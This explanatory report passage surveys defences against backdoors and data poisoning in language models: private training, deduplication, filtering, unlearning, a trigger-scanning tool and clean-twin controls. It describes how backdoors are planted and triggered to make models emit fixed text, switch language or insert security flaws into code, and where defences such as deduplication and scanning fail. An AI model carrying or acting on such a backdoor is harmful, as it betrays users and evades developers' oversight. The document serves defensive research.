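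To test memorization, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the real ones. None matched exactly or came within an edit distance of 10%, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some training text. The test measured extraction, which usually requires text to be repeated many times in the training data, so it provides little evidence about how well a membership inference attack would work.

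VaultGemma was the largest open model pretrained with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. Google has since applied differential privacy to larger models, but *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software, mentions only fine-tuning for models with several billion parameters. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale.

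Private fine-tuning suits an organization that wants to protect its own records, but it does not protect people whose data was in the pretraining corpus. It can also cancel the gain from fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles it had not seen. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims about AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

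Private training might stop some backdoors even when its formal guarantee is too weak to be meaningful. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts and found that at ε = 30 it learned only those it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none. A backdoor that depends on 250 documents might fail in the same way. But the GPT-2 runs had fewer than 600 examples per pass, and VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2, so the threshold depends on the size of the run. Repeating the gibberish experiment with private training would test whether it stops that backdoor.

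### Deduplication

Removing repeated text takes much less computation than private training, and many developers already do it to make training more efficient. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel argued in 2022 that it also reduces privacy risks in language models. In the OLMo 2 rerun, which controlled how many times each paper appeared, the reference ratio identified 79% of papers that appeared eight times and 6% of those that appeared once. A developer who found and removed seven of the eight copies could therefore expect a large drop in detection.

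Duplicates are hard to find. Comparing whole documents misses quoted passages, and exact matching misses reworded copies, which still exposed personal details in the *Hubble* models. Deduplication also does not protect a text that appears only once.

Deduplication is a weak defence against poisoning, because an attacker can easily vary the documents. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment shared only the trigger, and a rule strict enough to remove every short phrase that occurs 250 times would destroy a web corpus. When Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication filter to their simulation of poisoned comments, the number that survived did not change.

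### Filtering by source and content

A developer can also block sources it does not trust. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested include a blocklist of web addresses. Such a list could exclude a known propaganda network, but not a comment on an otherwise respectable page.

In the same simulation, the content filters would make an attacker post perhaps 18 times as many comments, although they do not detect poison itself. Paraphrasing also helps against unusual triggers, but much less against planted claims.

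A developer could also drop comments from crawled pages, or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. Few crawled pages have comments, so few would need to be altered. This proposed defence has not been tested. Its value depends on how reliably software can recognize comments across thousands of page designs, and on how much useful discussion would be lost.

### Clean training and deliberate unlearning

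Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor in Pythia only slowly, and a small amount may have no effect. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B by continuing its pretraining. They then trained the model on clean text for 20 steps, about 84 million tokens, and all the backdoors that had worked before still worked.

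Training on clean data removed backdoors much more effectively when the researchers inserted one backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the ordinary continuation in place, which teaches the model to ignore that trigger. Twenty steps of this training removed the targeted backdoor and sometimes others. For example, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case.

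Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown backdoor. Their results give this some support, but backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence still worked nearly 100% of the time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. This failure might matter most in practice, because an attacker's computer command seems more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. A developer would therefore have to guess what kind of backdoor to plant.

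### Scanning finished models

Someone who downloads a model cannot filter its training data but can examine its weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built for this purpose. Models with backdoors often reproduced their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and did so more accurately than they reproduced clean examples. The scanner uses this memorization, which is usually a privacy problem, to give the defender a short list of possible triggers, since searching all combinations of tokens would be impossible.

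The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks tokens.
2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Place each candidate string in front of some ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and make the model's normal answer unlikely. Keep the ten best candidates.
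4. Check whether any of the ten substantially changes what the model writes.

A candidate trigger does not have to match the real one exactly to set off the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the real trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of the six that inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For the fixed-output backdoors, it beat two earlier scanners on all four model families in the comparison. One of the earlier scanners could not finish scanning the smallest models within 24 hours, and the other had to be given the planted behaviour in advance.

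Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among them. A site that hosts thousands of models, nearly all of them clean, would need a far lower rate than a sample this small can confirm.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only through a company's interface. The search for candidates does not depend on the planted behaviour, but the user still needs some idea of what that behaviour might be, because the last step used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the method works best on fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends combining the scanner with other defences.

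The more serious gap for web poisoning is that all the test models acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. The researchers trained them on a small dataset until they stopped improving, which encourages memorization, and the scanner starts from the same chat formatting that the poisoned examples used. The scanner would have neither advantage if the poison were a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining. The trigger would still have appeared hundreds of times, so the model might reproduce it, but this has to be tested on models poisoned during pretraining.

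Triggers based on meaning are also harder to recover than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a topic. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to that topic. The experiment tested the idea that a model will leak its trigger, not Microsoft's whole procedure. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger based on meaning from a known planted behaviour, and succeeded in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

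Defences that reduce memorization could also make scanning for backdoors less effective. If a model cannot reproduce its training data, the scanner has nothing to search, even if the backdoor still works.

### Testing a defence on a clean model

Defences that alter a model can damage it. Benchmarks usually measure the damage as the accuracy that a poisoned model loses, and treat this as the cost of removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues argue that this figure is hard to interpret without a control. They propose running the same defence on a never-poisoned twin, a model trained with the same recipe and seed but with no poison, or too little to create a backdoor. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container:

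tare = accuracy of the twin before the defence − its accuracy afterwards

On a standard image benchmark, averaged over 11 seeds, the results in percentage points included:

| Defence | Loss in the poisoned model | Loss in the clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| SAU (adversarial unlearning) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 3.85 | 5.70 |

The two unlearning methods reduced accuracy more in the clean model than in the poisoned models, which had started about two points lower and so had less accuracy to lose.

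A defence can also appear to improve a model. For three attacks in the benchmark, the default settings never lowered the learning rate, which left the models undertrained. Defences that involve fine-tuning then raised accuracy by continuing the training. With one of these attacks, three such defences raised the clean twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points.

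The twin matters in practice because developers do not know whether their model is poisoned. If the probability that it is poisoned is p, the expected cost of a defence is

(1 − p) × loss in a clean model + p × loss in a poisoned model

With p at 1%, I-BAU would cost about 5.7 points, not the 3.85 that a benchmark would report.

This evidence comes from small image classifiers. Xu and colleagues also ran one exploratory check with language models but base no claims on it. The reasoning still applies to any model, and published tests on language models often lack the control. For instance, Bouger and colleagues gave a poisoned model extra clean training for comparison, which shows that ordinary forgetting did not remove the backdoors. To learn how much the unlearning harms a clean model, they would need to run it on one that never had a backdoor.
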